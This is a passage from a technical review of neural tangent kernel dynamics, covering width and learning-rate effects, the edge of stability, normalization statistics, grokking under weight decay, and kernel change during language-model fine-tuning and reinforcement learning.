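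The settings differ as well. Vyas and colleagues used a network with a single output and initialized it with the scaling that makes the kernel constant at infinite width. In their experiments, making the network very wide brought its performance closer to its kernel's. They stopped the plot when training error reached 5%, whereas Loo and colleagues followed their ResNet-18 for 100 epochs, about 70 of them after it had essentially fitted the data.

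That last difference helps reconcile the results. In Loo and colleagues' runs, the kernel settled at about the time the network finished fitting its images. Vyas and colleagues saw the kernel improve until the data were nearly fitted, and expected it to settle once the loss approached zero. Both results are consistent with a kernel that keeps changing while the network still makes errors, as its equation of motion suggests. On this reading, the kernel settles when fitting is nearly done rather than after a fixed number of epochs.

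Learning the kernel may take most of the training time. *The proton structure one mode at a time* (2026) describes a network that fits the inner structure of the proton. In two of its settings, a linear model built on the late kernel reached the correct function within 500 epochs, while the network was still on a plateau a factor of two below it. If the network had started with that kernel, it would have learned the function almost at once. In the two-stage account, by contrast, the kernel forms quickly and a long linear fit follows.

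### What is still in dispute

In all of the studies, the kernel moves much faster per epoch at the start of training and keeps moving afterwards. Researchers disagree about whether there is a distinct transition between the two periods. Vyas and colleagues see one continuous process, in which the kernel's error falls along the same line from the first epoch until the data are nearly fitted. Zhou and colleagues see a transition, because the kernel's movement becomes confined at about the same time as the network stops being sensitive to tiny changes in its weights.

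Both accounts could be right about the same network. The large-eigenvalue directions, which dominate the kernel distance, might settle into a cone early on, while the small-eigenvalue directions, which determine the last few points of accuracy, keep improving at a steady rate. Testing this would require fitting centred linear models to logarithmically spaced checkpoints of a ResNet-20 or VGG-16, and measuring kernel distances from several reference checkpoints in the same run. If the kernel's error kept falling along a straight line after the distances had levelled off, the early transition would be real, but we would learn little from it about when the features stop improving.

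## How do width and learning rate affect the kernel's movement?

The studies that disagree about how long the kernel keeps changing used networks with different widths, scalings and learning rates, all of which affect how far the kernel moves. Under the standard theoretical scaling, the kernel moves less as the layers widen, but other scalings keep it moving at any width. Larger learning rates leave the kernel better aligned with the labels.

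### Why the kernel moves less in wider networks

Most software writes a network with one hidden layer of $n$ units as $f(x)=\sum_i a_i\,\phi(w_i x)$, where $\phi$ is the activation function, the input weights $w_i$ start at a typical size of 1, and the output weights $a_i$ start at about $1/\sqrt n$. The scaling behind most NTK theory moves that factor out of the weights:

$$f(x)=\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i\,\phi(w_i x),$$

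with all weights of size 1. As Golikov, Pokonechnyy and Korviakov (2022) explain in *Neural Tangent Kernel: A Survey*, the two forms give the same random functions at initialization but train differently.

Under the NTK scaling, training a network of width $n$ moves each weight by about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 1% of its starting size if there are 10,000 units. The output still changes by an amount of order one because it adds up the effects of these changes across all $n$ units. The kernel barely changes because it is an average over the units, and each unit's weights have moved only slightly.

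The two-weight network shows how quickly the movement fades. Put $n$ copies of it side by side, so that

$$f(x)=\frac1{\sqrt n}\sum_{i=1}^n a_i b_i\,x.$$

Start with every $a_i=1$, half of the $b_i$ at 1 and the other half at $-1$, so the output is zero. Under gradient flow, the two weights of each unit in the first half grow by a common factor, while those in the second half shrink by the same factor. The kernel is then exactly

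$$K(x,x')=2\sqrt{1+f^2/n}\;xx',$$

where $f$ is the current output at $x=1$. The table shows the factor in front of $xx'$ after training has raised that output to 3. The last column uses the mean-field scaling, which divides the sum by $n$ instead of $\sqrt n$ and multiplies the learning rate by $n$.

| Units | Factor at the start | Factor at the end, NTK scaling | Factor at the end, mean-field scaling |
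|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4.69 | 6.32 |
| 100 | 2 | 2.09 | 6.32 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 2.0009 | 6.32 |

In wide networks with the NTK scaling, the kernel's growth is proportional to $1/n$, where $n$ is the width. Golikov and colleagues derive the same rate for the kernel's drift in general networks with smooth activations, but their derivation relies on a conjecture proved only in some cases. Jacot and colleagues saw the effect in a small experiment. After 200 training steps, the kernel of a network with layers of 500 units had visibly grown, while that of a network with layers of 10,000 units was almost unchanged.

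At a given width, the kernel moves more in a deeper network. *Finite Depth and Width Corrections to the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2019) proves that in a fully connected ReLU network, the kernel's average change in the first training step grows exponentially with the ratio of depth to width. With 1,000 units per layer, the average change in that step is therefore larger in a 100-layer network than in a three-layer one.

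### Scalings that keep the kernel moving

In the mean-field scaling, each weight moves by an amount comparable to its starting size, regardless of the number of units $n$. The NTK-scaled network is the mean-field network with its output multiplied by $\sqrt n$, so widening it works like increasing the constant that Chizat and colleagues used to make training lazy.

The default parameterization in most software also leads to a fixed kernel. Its initial kernel grows in proportion to the width $n$, so training at a constant learning rate becomes unstable once the network is wide enough. Yang and Hu (2020) show in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that the learning rate has to shrink as $1/n$ to keep training stable, and confirm this with a ReLU network trained on CIFAR-10. With that correction, the output weights move by only about $1/n$ from a starting size of $1/\sqrt n$,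 and the kernel stops moving in the infinite-width limit.

Yang and Hu proved that, for a broad family of scalings, if training neither blows up nor stalls at infinite width, then either the last hidden layer's activations change or the network follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The result covers training times that don't grow with width. They stress that it concerns the infinite-width limit, so it doesn't contradict the feature learning seen in ordinary networks.

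They also proposed the maximal-update scaling, which lets every layer's weights move as much as possible without making training unstable. Compared with the software default, it multiplies the first layer by $\sqrt n$ and divides the last by $\sqrt n$, which allows a learning rate that doesn't depend on width. With one hidden layer, it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. On a word-embedding task and a few-shot image task, the infinitely wide network under this scaling did better than both the NTK and finite networks, and the finite networks came closer to it as their width increased. The NTK's word embeddings remained essentially random.

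*Tensor Programs IVb* (2023) proves that a similar divide between fixed and changing kernels exists for optimizers such as Adam, although the fixed-kernel side becomes a nonlinear version of kernel training. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Quadratic Forms*, find the same divide in a model that keeps only the linear and quadratic terms of a network's dependence on its weights. In that model, the kernel stays constant if the quadratic terms shrink fast enough as the network widens, and otherwise it changes on the same timescale as the loss.

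Whether a fixed kernel rules out feature learning depends on what counts as a feature. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) argues that features can be defined so that they evolve even in the lazy limit, because tiny changes in many units can add up to a substantial change in the output. The tangent features still stay fixed in this limit.

### Accuracy peaks at a middle width

Vyas and colleagues tested the effect of width under the NTK scaling. They trained their convolutional network to tell dogs from horses on 4,000 images, varying its width from 16 to 1,024 channels in the first layer. For each width, they also trained a linear model on the tangent features at initialization.

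As width grew, the initial kernel steadily improved towards the infinite-width kernel. The network's error first fell, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. Vyas and colleagues saw a stronger performance decline on the house-number task, where a smaller training set of 1,000 images let them test widths up to 4,096 channels. A fully connected network on a synthetic task behaved the same way.

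The accuracy curve suggests that wide networks lose the advantage of an adaptable kernel, but this is an inference because Vyas and colleagues didn't measure how far the kernel moved at each width. The decline in accuracy also depends on the scaling, since Yang and Hu's networks kept improving as they approached their infinite-width limit.

The width at which a network starts to behave like its kernel also seems to depend on the amount of data. Vyas and colleagues measured the exponent that describes how quickly error falls with more training images. It was 0.276 at width 16, 0.307 at width 64 and 0.279 at width 1,024, compared with 0.213 for the infinite-width kernel, so by this measure even the widest network was still far from its kernel. They note that the theory applies when the width is much larger than the number of training examples, while most networks in practice are trained on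 far more examples than they have units per layer.

### Trace and effective rank as layers widen

In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou and colleagues measured the kernel directly on 128 test images. They trained fully connected ReLU networks with three and four layers on 100 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST or CIFAR-10, and averaged over 20 initializations at each width.

The trace rose throughout training. After an initial phase, every tenfold fall in the training loss added about the same amount to the trace, whatever the width. But wider networks started with a larger trace, so the relative growth was smaller. Nikolaou and colleagues measure this with the trace ratio,

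$$\beta=\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\,K_{\min}-\mathrm{Tr}\,K_0}{\mathrm{Tr}\,K_0},$$

where $K_0$ is the initial kernel and $K_{\min}$ is the kernel when the test loss is lowest. Above a certain width, $\beta$ fell as the width to the power $-0.8$ in the shallower networks and $-0.7$ in the deeper ones. Ten times more units therefore reduced the relative growth five- or sixfold. The $1/n$ rate would give a tenfold reduction, but that theory assumes gradient flow, and these networks trained with Adam.

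The effective rank fell during much of training, as expected if the kernel concentrates on a few task-relevant directions. The tangent features were first rescaled to equal length so that inputs with large gradients wouldn't dominate. In a separate experiment on four CIFAR-10 classes, the rank fell and then rose, and it rose more when the training set contained more distinct images and fewer noisy copies. This may help explain why other studies disagree about whether the rank rises or falls.

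Nikolaou and colleagues compared networks at their lowest test loss and found that the effective rank increased with width up to a point and then levelled off, in most cases at about the width where the trace ratio began to fall. They interpret this width as the largest that supports feature learning, and put it at about 500 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 for CIFAR-10.

These widths apply to small Adam learning rates and standard initialization, where the variance of the random weights is one over the number of inputs to each unit. Nikolaou and colleagues chose this setup because it approaches the fixed-kernel limit. Under the maximal-update scaling, Yang and Hu's result implies that feature learning does not disappear at any width. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that large language models have layers more than ten times wider than these transition widths. But those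 models train on vastly more than 100 examples, so the comparison is weak evidence of where the transition would be for them.

Neither measure detects rotation, so feature learning might also continue above these widths without showing up in them.

### The edge of stability

The learning rate limits how large the kernel can grow. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on the loss $\tfrac12hw^2$, where $h$ is the curvature, multiplies $w$ by $1-\eta h$ at each step. If $h$ is greater than $2/\eta$, this factor is below $-1$, so each step takes $w$ across the minimum and further away from it.

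For a neural network, the relevant curvature is the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the loss's matrix of second derivatives (the Hessian). As Jiang and colleagues recount, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found in 2021 that when a network trains on all its data at every step, the sharpness rises to about $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, and then hovers there. They called this the edge of stability. With squared loss, the kernel's largest eigenvalue is nearly proportional to the sharpness, so it stops growing too.

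The two-weight network shows how large steps hold it back. Train $f(x)=abx$ from $a=1$, $b=2$ on the input 1 with target 3. At any solution, the sharpness equals the kernel's factor $a^2+b^2$. Tiny steps end at a factor of 6.7. At a learning rate of 0.31, the stability limit is $2/0.31=6.45$, so training can't settle there. The output overshoots the target in alternate directions, and each step with error $e$ multiplies the difference between the squared weights by a factor slightly below one:

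$$b^2-a^2\;\to\;(1-\eta^2e^2)\,(b^2-a^2).$$

Gradient flow would keep this difference constant. Here the oscillation makes the weights more equal, which lowers $a^2+b^2$ until the solution is stable. Training ends at a factor of about 6.2.

The catapult effect happens when the learning rate is too large for the initial kernel. The loss rises sharply, the large errors shrink the kernel's largest eigenvalue, and training then converges in a flatter region. If the learning rate is much too large, training diverges instead. Jiang and colleagues credit this finding to Lewkowycz, Bahri and colleagues (2020), who studied wide networks.

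A large learning rate can therefore move a kernel that would otherwise stay fixed. Yang and Hu discuss a simple model in which a large learning rate takes the network out of the fixed-kernel regime after a time that grows with the logarithm of the width. This is consistent with their theorem, which covers only training times that don't grow with the width.

The edge of stability also appears with optimizers other than plain gradient descent. *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports runs of 200,000 steps each with 10 optimizers at many learning rates. At the highest learning rates, the sharpness was inversely proportional to the effective learning rate, with a constant that depended on the optimizer. With small random batches, the limit is less precise, and the sharpness doesn't always settle at a predictable value.

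### Larger learning rates give better-aligned kernels

Jiang and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected network on about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes, using all the images at every step. Each run started from the same weights, used a different learning rate, and stopped at roughly the same training loss. The runs with larger learning rates ended with higher kernel-target alignment. More of the label vector lay along the kernel's leading eigenvectors, so the kernel had changed direction as well as scale.

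The alignment rose mostly in short bursts while the sharpness was falling. The table follows one run at a learning rate of 0.1.

| Training steps | Sharpness | Change in alignment per step |
|---|---|---|
| 72–75 | falling | +0.0029 |
| 75–96 | rising | +0.0003 |
| 96–102 | falling | +0.0048 |
| 102–117 | rising | −0.0014 |
| 117–120 | falling | +0.0065 |

The 12 steps with falling sharpness raised the alignment by 0.057 in total, while the 36 steps with rising sharpness lowered it by 0.015.

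Jiang and colleagues explain the pattern with a two-layer linear network, whose kernel is again $c^2X^\top X+vv^\top$, with output weight $c$ and activations $v$. Once training is under way, $v$ points nearly along the labels, so the second term is the part of the kernel that knows about the task. The sharpness is approximately proportional to $c^2$. Training then goes through a cycle:

1. While the sharpness is below $2/\eta$, training follows gradient flow, and both $c^2$ and the length of $v$ grow.
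2. The sharpness passes $2/\eta$. The error starts to oscillate along the leading eigenvector of $X^\top X$, and the oscillation grows.
3. The error becomes so large that $c^2$ starts to shrink. The length of $v$ continues to grow because of a term proportional to $\eta^2$, which gradient flow doesn't have.
4. The sharpness falls below $2/\eta$, the oscillation dies down, and the cycle starts again.

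Over many cycles, $c^2$ fluctuates around a fixed value while $v$ tends to get longer, so the label part of the kernel grows relative to the data part. For example, if $c^2X^\top X$ is $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ and the two labels are equal, the alignment rises from 0.77 to 0.93 as the squared length of $v$ grows from 1 to 4.

The proof assumes that the inputs have a few dominant directions and that the loss after each spike is no higher than it was before. Jiang and colleagues extended the proof only partly to two-layer ReLU networks. They also tested the explanation in the four-layer network using the central flow, a smooth equation that averages out the oscillations of gradient descent but keeps their effect as a penalty on sharpness. The alignment along this flow matched that of gradient descent. When they dropped the penalty partway through and continued with plain gradient flow, the alignment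 ended up lower, which is good evidence that the limit on sharpness causes some of the extra alignment.

Their result also held for random batches of 256 and 1,024 images, although those runs had no clear cycles. Vyas and colleagues found that the learning rate also affects how quickly error falls with more data. Tripling their usual rate raised the exponent of this decline from 0.307 to 0.333. Cutting the rate tenfold lowered the exponent to 0.262, and cutting it a thousandfold lowered it to 0.204, close to the infinite-width kernel's 0.213. On a synthetic task where they could train at even smaller rates, the network still did better than its kernels, so large steps help but may not fully explain the network's advantage.

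### What a learning-rate cut does to the kernel velocity

If the kernel follows a smooth path, a tenfold cut in the learning rate lowers its measured velocity about a hundredfold. The same is true if the kernel moves in a random walk, because each step is a tenth as long.

The features may still be changing despite this drop. When steps are small, a lower learning rate takes the network along nearly the same path more slowly, so ten epochs after the cut cover about as much of the path as one epoch before it. To compare runs, Jiang and colleagues plot the kernel distance against the sum of the learning rates over all steps, which removes this effect.

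In their low-learning-rate comparison, Fort and colleagues trained for 1,000 epochs at a rate of 0.001. Multiplying the learning rate by the number of epochs gives the same total as 10 epochs at 0.1. The kernel had little opportunity to move, which helps explain why freezing it hurt performance so little.

A learning rate cut can also start new changes in the kernel. It raises the stability limit from $2/\eta$ to $20/\eta$, which allows the kernel's largest eigenvalue to grow again. It also reduces the noise from random batches, so the training loss usually drops sharply. This fits the results for Li and colleagues' ResNet-18, where the kernels from different training methods diverged only after the first cut. A velocity curve could therefore show the kernel changing slowly just as an important change in its direction begins.

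### Why normalization statistics must be frozen

Batch normalization subtracts a mean from each unit's input and divides by a standard deviation. During ordinary training, both come from the current batch, so the output on one image depends on the other images in the batch, and a pair of images has no single kernel value. At test time the network uses running averages of the means and standard deviations instead, which makes the kernel well defined for given values of those averages.

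Take one normalized unit with an output weight, $f(x)=a\,(wx-\mu)/\sigma$, where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running averages. Its kernel is

$$K(x,x')=\frac{a^2xx'+(wx-\mu)(wx'-\mu)}{\sigma^2}.$$

With $a=w=\sigma=1$ and $\mu=0$, the kernel value between the inputs 1 and 3 is 6. If $\mu$ drifts to 2, the kernel value falls to 2, although neither weight has moved. A step on one input then changes the output on the other by a third as much as before. The kernel distance for these two inputs is only 0.017, so it barely reflects the change.

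Linearized training assumes the tangent features are fixed. If the running averages continue to update, the linear model learns weights for one set of features and applies them to another. This is why accuracy collapsed when Loo and colleagues left the averages free, even though the kernel distance was tiny. Freezing the averages at the switch avoids the problem. Group normalization, which Jiang and colleagues used in their ResNet-20, also avoids it because it computes means and standard deviations separately for each image and keeps no running averages.

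## Can features change after the training data are fitted?

In the image classifiers described so far, the kernel starts to change more slowly at about the time the network finishes fitting its training images. Some networks trained on small arithmetic tasks behave differently. They soon label every training example correctly, but their test accuracy stays near chance for thousands of steps before climbing to nearly 100%. Power, Burda and colleagues first described this delayed generalization, called grokking, in 2022.

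The usual task is modular addition, in which the network adds two numbers and gives the remainder after dividing by a fixed number. With 97 as the divisor, 60 + 50 gives 13. The network trains on some of the possible pairs and has to predict the answers for the rest.

Pracher, de Jong and colleagues (2026), in *A Spectral Theory of Grokking*, followed the kernel of a small ReLU network trained on half of the input pairs for arithmetic modulo 97. They averaged the kernel's entries over each pair of correct answers, which gives a 97 by 97 matrix. A periodic pattern in this matrix grew stronger between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy had levelled off for much of that time. The matrix's leading eigenvectors became waves across the 97 answers, a natural structure for numbers that wrap around. *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) also uses the kernel's eigenvectors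 to find the features of small networks trained on modular arithmetic.

This case is the clearest counterexample to a general rule that features freeze early, because the features that matter for new inputs form after the training accuracy has stopped improving. It is consistent with the kernel's equation of motion, in which nonzero residuals drive the change. Residuals can remain nonzero at perfect accuracy, which only requires the correct class to have the largest output. For example, if the outputs for two classes are 0.6 and 0.4 and the targets are 1 and 0, the prediction is correct but the residuals are −0.4 and 0.4.

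### Test accuracy can also rise late with fixed features

Grokking doesn't by itself prove that features have changed. The linear model $f(x)=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ always has the kernel $x\cdot x'$. Suppose the correct function is $x_1$, the only training example is $(1,0)$ with target 1, and the weights start at $w_1=0$ and $w_2=5$. With a learning rate of 0.1, $w_1$ comes within 1% of its target in about 50 steps.

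The training example has no effect on $w_2$, so only weight decay reduces it. With a weight decay of 0.0001, each step shrinks $w_2$ by $0.1\times0.0001$ of its value, or one part in 100,000. The prediction on the test input $(0,1)$ should be 0, but it is still 1.8 after 100,000 steps and 0.03 after 500,000.

*Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (Kim, 2026) works out this effect for linear models in general. Moving the weights in some directions changes the predictions on new inputs but not on any training input. Only weight decay moves the weights along them, so the test error from these directions fades slowly after the training data are fitted. Because this happens in linear models, whose features are fixed, researchers have to measure the kernel or the activations directly to show that features change during grokking, as Pracher and colleagues did.

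### The lazy-to-rich explanation

Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, proposed that a network which groks first fits its data with a nearly fixed kernel and only later learns features. Their main example is a two-layer network,

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\phi(w_i\cdot x),\qquad \phi(h)=h+\frac{\epsilon}{2}h^2,\qquad y(x)=\tfrac12(\beta\cdot x)^2.$$

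The target $y$ depends only on the input's component along one direction, $\beta$. A large output scale $\alpha$ makes training lazier, and $\epsilon$ controls how well the initial kernel suits the task. Up to an overall scale, the kernel is

$$K(x,x')=(x\cdot x')\,\big(1+\epsilon\,\bar w\cdot(x+x')+\epsilon^2\,x^\top Mx'\big),$$

where $\bar w$ is the average of the weight vectors $w_i$ and $M$ is the average of $w_iw_i^\top$. At the start, $\bar w$ is about zero and $M$ is about the identity, so no direction is special. For inputs with $D$ dimensions, the kernel's eigenvalue is about $1/D$ for linear functions but only of order $1/D^2$ for quadratic ones like the target.

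The network therefore fits the training data largely with a linear function that is wrong everywhere else, and the test loss rises. After one or two thousand epochs, the weights begin to align with $\beta$, $M$ grows along that direction, and the test loss falls. Increasing $\alpha$ lengthened the delay before the test loss fell, while a small enough $\alpha$ removed it. A smaller $\epsilon$ also lengthened the delay but led to a lower final test loss, because the network's initial features were no longer enough.

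These runs used plain gradient descent without weight decay, and the weight norm grew during training. Kumar and colleagues conclude that falling weight norms, a popular earlier explanation, can't be the general cause of grokking. They argue that large initial weights lead to grokking by making training lazy. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) still describes the causal relationship between weight norm and delayed generalization as unclear.

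### The kernel moves before test accuracy rises

In *Delays in generalization match delayed changes in representational geometry*, Zheng, Daruwalla and colleagues (2024) found that the kernel changed substantially before test performance improved on image classification tasks. This contradicts the lazy-to-rich account in its simple form, which implies that the kernel stays near its initial state until test accuracy starts to rise. Manifold capacity, which measures how efficiently a linear classifier can separate the classes' activations, rose sharply at the same time as test accuracy.

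These results may be compatible if the kernel changes early but becomes useful late. In *Feature Learning Dynamics under Grokking in a Sparse Parity Task*, Sanguino Baustiste, Bachmann and colleagues trained networks to find the product of a few hidden inputs, each $+1$ or $-1$. While the network was overfitting, the kernel's leading eigenfunctions corresponded to features that didn't generalize to new examples. Later, these eigenfunctions aligned with the inputs that determine the answer.

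*Two Speeds of Learning* separates the representation (the activations of the last hidden layer) from the readout (the weights that turn them into outputs). It measures the representation by its critical dimension, roughly the smallest number of random projections that still leaves the classes linearly separable. On modular addition, sparse parity and the composition of permutations, 5% to 50% of the total fall in critical dimension on test inputs came before test accuracy started to rise. On training inputs, 20% to 80% of the fall came before that point. The features improved throughout the plateau in test accuracy, but the readout fitted the training examples faster.

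The alignment of the last layer's kernel with the labels is consistent with this. Before test accuracy rose, alignment was much higher on training inputs than on test inputs, and the gap closed as the network generalized. Runs without grokking had a much smaller gap. But in a run with deliberately wrong labels mixed in, alignment fell while test accuracy was falling.

The same study challenges an earlier example of grokking on MNIST digits. That example multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used only 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. A linear classifier fitted to the activations became less accurate before test accuracy rose, so the features at first got worse. With ordinary initial weights and the full training set, the delay in test accuracy disappeared.

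*Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (Singh, Misra and Orvieto, 2026) questions part of the evidence from Kumar and colleagues, who had also removed grokking from a small transformer by lowering $\alpha$. Kumar and colleagues divide the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ to keep runs comparable. This is right for squared loss and plain gradient descent, but the transformer used the optimizer AdamW, which largely cancels the scale of the gradients, so the correction changes the size of the steps. If Kumar and colleagues applied the correction at $\alpha=0.15$, where grokking vanished, the learning rate rose 44-fold.

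When Singh and colleagues kept the learning rate constant, the trend reversed, and a larger $\alpha$ made the transformer generalize sooner. Its activations also changed throughout training, with no lazy phase. Their objection doesn't affect the polynomial example, which used squared loss and plain gradient descent, but it suggests that a strictly lazy first phase can lead to grokking without being required for it. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) gives similar evidence. In networks given a bias towards the task's true structure, the activations separated the classes thousands of epochs before test accuracy jumped.

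### How weight decay keeps the kernel moving

Kumar and colleagues showed that late feature learning can happen without weight decay, but many examples of grokking use it. Pracher and colleagues explain what it contributes. Their theory covers squared loss and homogeneous networks, in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. For a ReLU network with one hidden layer and no biases, the power is 2. The argument has three steps:

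1. Weight decay constantly shrinks the outputs, so the network never quite reaches its targets. If the kernel is fixed, the residual along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $\kappa$ settles at
$$r=-\frac{2\lambda}{\kappa+2\lambda}\,y,$$
where $\lambda$ is the weight decay and $y$ is the component of the targets along that eigenvector. With $\lambda=0.01$, a direction with eigenvalue 10 keeps 0.2% of its target as error, and a direction with eigenvalue 0.1 keeps 17%.
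2. These leftover residuals drive the kernel. For a single direction that matters to the task, $d\kappa/dt=-a\,r-2\lambda\kappa$, where $a$ is the strength of the residual's effect on the kernel. The first term strengthens the direction and the second is the direct shrinkage from weight decay.
3. The residual adjusts quickly and the kernel slowly, so the first formula can stand in for $r$ in the second:
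$$\frac{d\kappa}{dt}=2\lambda\left(\frac{a\,y}{\kappa+2\lambda}-\kappa\right).$$

The whole right-hand side is multiplied by $\lambda$. Halving a small weight decay halves the leftover error, which halves the speed at which the kernel grows. The natural unit of time is therefore $1/\lambda$, or $1/(\eta\lambda)$ training steps at learning rate $\eta$. The kernel changes smoothly, but the predicted label of a test example becomes correct only when the correct output exceeds every other output. If this happens for many test examples at about the same value of $\kappa$, accuracy jumps.

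To test this, Pracher and colleagues trained 7,560 small networks on addition modulo 23, with different learning rates $\eta$ and weight decays $\lambda$, for 24,000 steps each. The number of steps before test accuracy began to rise was proportional to $1/(\eta\lambda)$. A grid of 1,890 small transformers gave the same scaling, although transformers aren't homogeneous.

The scaling alone is weak evidence for the theory because Kim's fixed-feature models show the same scaling. The theory also doesn't predict absolute times. To match the boundary between the runs that generalized in time and those that didn't, Pracher and colleagues had to multiply the predicted time by about 25. They also inferred the kernel strengths from that boundary instead of measuring them.

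A separate experiment is better evidence that the kernel matters. It compared 40 pairs of networks, with identical starting weights within each pair. For the first 3,000 of 30,000 training steps, one network in each pair had an extra penalty that pulled its kernel towards that of an already trained network. The penalized networks reached 50% test accuracy after about 13,500 steps on average, compared with 20,200 for the others. The penalty may have changed more than the kernel directions in the theory, but a better kernel early in training did make the networks generalize sooner.

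### How long is the timescale?

With a learning rate of 0.1 and a weight decay of 0.0001, $1/(\eta\lambda)$ is 100,000 steps. Momentum, which adds a fraction $\beta$ of the previous step to each new one, can shorten this. Kim shows that when the weight decay is part of the gradient, the timescale in linear models becomes

$$\frac{1-\beta}{\eta\lambda}.$$

At the common setting $\beta=0.9$, this timescale is about 10,000 steps. If the optimizer applies weight decay directly to the weights instead of through the momentum, the timescale returns to 100,000 steps. Pracher and colleagues tested their theory only without momentum, so momentum's effect on their kernel dynamics is an extrapolation from Kim's result.

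| Optimizer | Steps | Epochs on CIFAR-10, with 391 steps each |
|---|---|---|
| No momentum | 100,000 | 256 |
| Momentum 0.9, decay in the gradient | 10,000 | 26 |
| Momentum 0.9, decay applied directly | 100,000 | 256 |

For example, a 160-epoch CIFAR-10 run might use the second optimizer and cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 80. The first half has 31,280 steps, or about three timescales. After the cut the timescale is 100,000 steps, so the second half covers at most a third of one. Weight decay would have time to reshape the kernel before the cut but little time afterwards.

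This compares only step counts. Image classifiers usually have normalization layers, train on random batches and use a different loss, none of which the theory covers. Their test accuracy also rises along with their training accuracy, so there is no plateau in test accuracy for weight decay to end.

### What decides between early settling and late change?

**The scale of the initial weights.** Large initial weights keep training lazy until weight decay has shrunk them. Slides from Microsoft (2024) present a theorem by Lyu, Jin and colleagues for homogeneous networks with a very large initial scale $\alpha$ and very small weight decay $\lambda$. The network behaves like an SVM on its initial kernel until just before a time of about $(\log\alpha)/\lambda$. Just after that time, it meets the conditions for a solution that no longer depends on the initial kernel. Making the initial weights ten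 times larger delays the switch by about $2.3/\lambda$, which is 230,000 steps at the learning rate and weight decay above, without momentum.

Whether a network groks depends on the task and the amount of data. In Kumar and colleagues' polynomial example, the initial kernel needs on the order of $D^2$ training examples, while a network that learns features needs on the order of $D$. Grokking appears between these two amounts. With too few examples the network never generalizes, and with very many the test loss follows the training loss. They also used eigenvectors of the initial kernel as labels. The network generalized at once with the leading eigenvector, grokked with the 70th, and never generalized with the 100th.

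By this standard, CIFAR-10 needs new features, since a linear model on the initial kernel reached only 34% accuracy in Loo and colleagues' experiment. With standard initial weights, the features start changing in the first epoch, so most of the change comes before the network has fitted the training images.

**Weight decay.** *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the move from the lazy to the rich solution, which tends to come later and less sharply without it. Too much weight decay hinders this move. In Pracher and colleagues' grid, networks with a weight decay above roughly 0.0008 could no longer fit their training data.

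**The length of training.** In the same grid, the networks needed about 2.6 timescales to generalize, and the transformers about one. Runs with a smaller product of learning rate and weight decay ended with perfect or nearly perfect training accuracy but poor test accuracy. According to the theory, many of them would have generalized with more training, so even if a kernel looks settled when a run stops, most of its useful change may come later.

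## Does the same pattern hold in transformers and language models?

Researchers have measured the kernel far less often in transformers than in convolutional image classifiers. Most direct measurements in transformers come from a vision transformer trained from scratch and from language models measured before and after fine-tuning. Nearly all the evidence on pretraining large language models is indirect.

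### A vision transformer that settles early

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* trained a vision transformer for 800 epochs on 50 ImageNet classes as a masked autoencoder, which learns to fill in hidden patches of an image. The paper computed the kernel on ten fixed images at various epochs and compared it with a "canonical kernel", the limit that its theory predicts. The difference fell sharply within 50 epochs and stayed near zero. The ten-by-ten kernel matrices looked the same from epoch 219 to the end.

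A falling learning rate can't explain this. The rate was still at 87% of its peak at epoch 219, after rising for the first 40 epochs and then following a cosine curve downwards. The vision transformer also looks much slower than Fort and colleagues' ResNet-20 when training is measured in epochs, but not when it is measured in steps. ImageNet has at most about 1,300 images per class, so with batches of 2,048 an epoch lasted at most 32 steps, and 50 epochs at most 1,600. The ResNet-20 slowed down after two to three epochs of 391 steps, or about 800 to 1,200 steps.

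Ten images can't show much more than this, because they can't cover 50 classes and their kernel has only 55 distinct entries and at most ten eigenvectors. If the kernel kept improving along weak directions, as Vyas and colleagues found in a small convolutional network, the improvement probably wouldn't show up in a matrix this small. The researchers also don't explain how they computed the canonical kernel. If they took it from the end of the run, the difference had to approach zero. Their convergence proof doesn't settle the matter, because it assumes from the start that the network evolves as if trained under a fixed kernel.

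### Why a pretrained model may stay near its tangent model

Fine-tuning continues to train a pretrained model on a narrower task, usually with a very low learning rate. Each weight moves only a little, but billions of small, coordinated changes can add up to a useful change in the output. Very wide networks train lazily for the same reason.

Malladi, Wettig and colleagues developed this idea for language models in 2022. According to Tomihari's *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026), they showed in theory and in experiments that prompt-based fine-tuning behaves as a kernel method would predict. This kind of fine-tuning presents the task as a text to complete, so the model can use the word predictions it already has. *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization* (2026) proves that the kernel of a pretrained transformer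 stays stable during further training if the network is wide enough.

Fine-tuning resembles an experiment by Fort and colleagues in which a ResNet-20, trained at a low learning rate from a partly trained checkpoint, did no better than a linear model.

### Reinforcement learning barely moves the kernel

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model generates answers to problems, a program checks them, and training makes the correct answers more likely. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) compared this with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce answers it is given.

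They computed the empirical NTK of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a language model with about three billion weights, on 256 samples before and after fine-tuning. They used only the weights of the MLP layers (the fully connected layers between the attention layers) and measured the relative change of each kernel entry,

$$\frac{|K_{\text{after}}(x,x')-K_{\text{before}}(x,x')|}{|K_{\text{before}}(x,x')|}.$$

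After reinforcement learning, the changes clustered tightly around zero. After supervised fine-tuning, they were much larger and more spread out.

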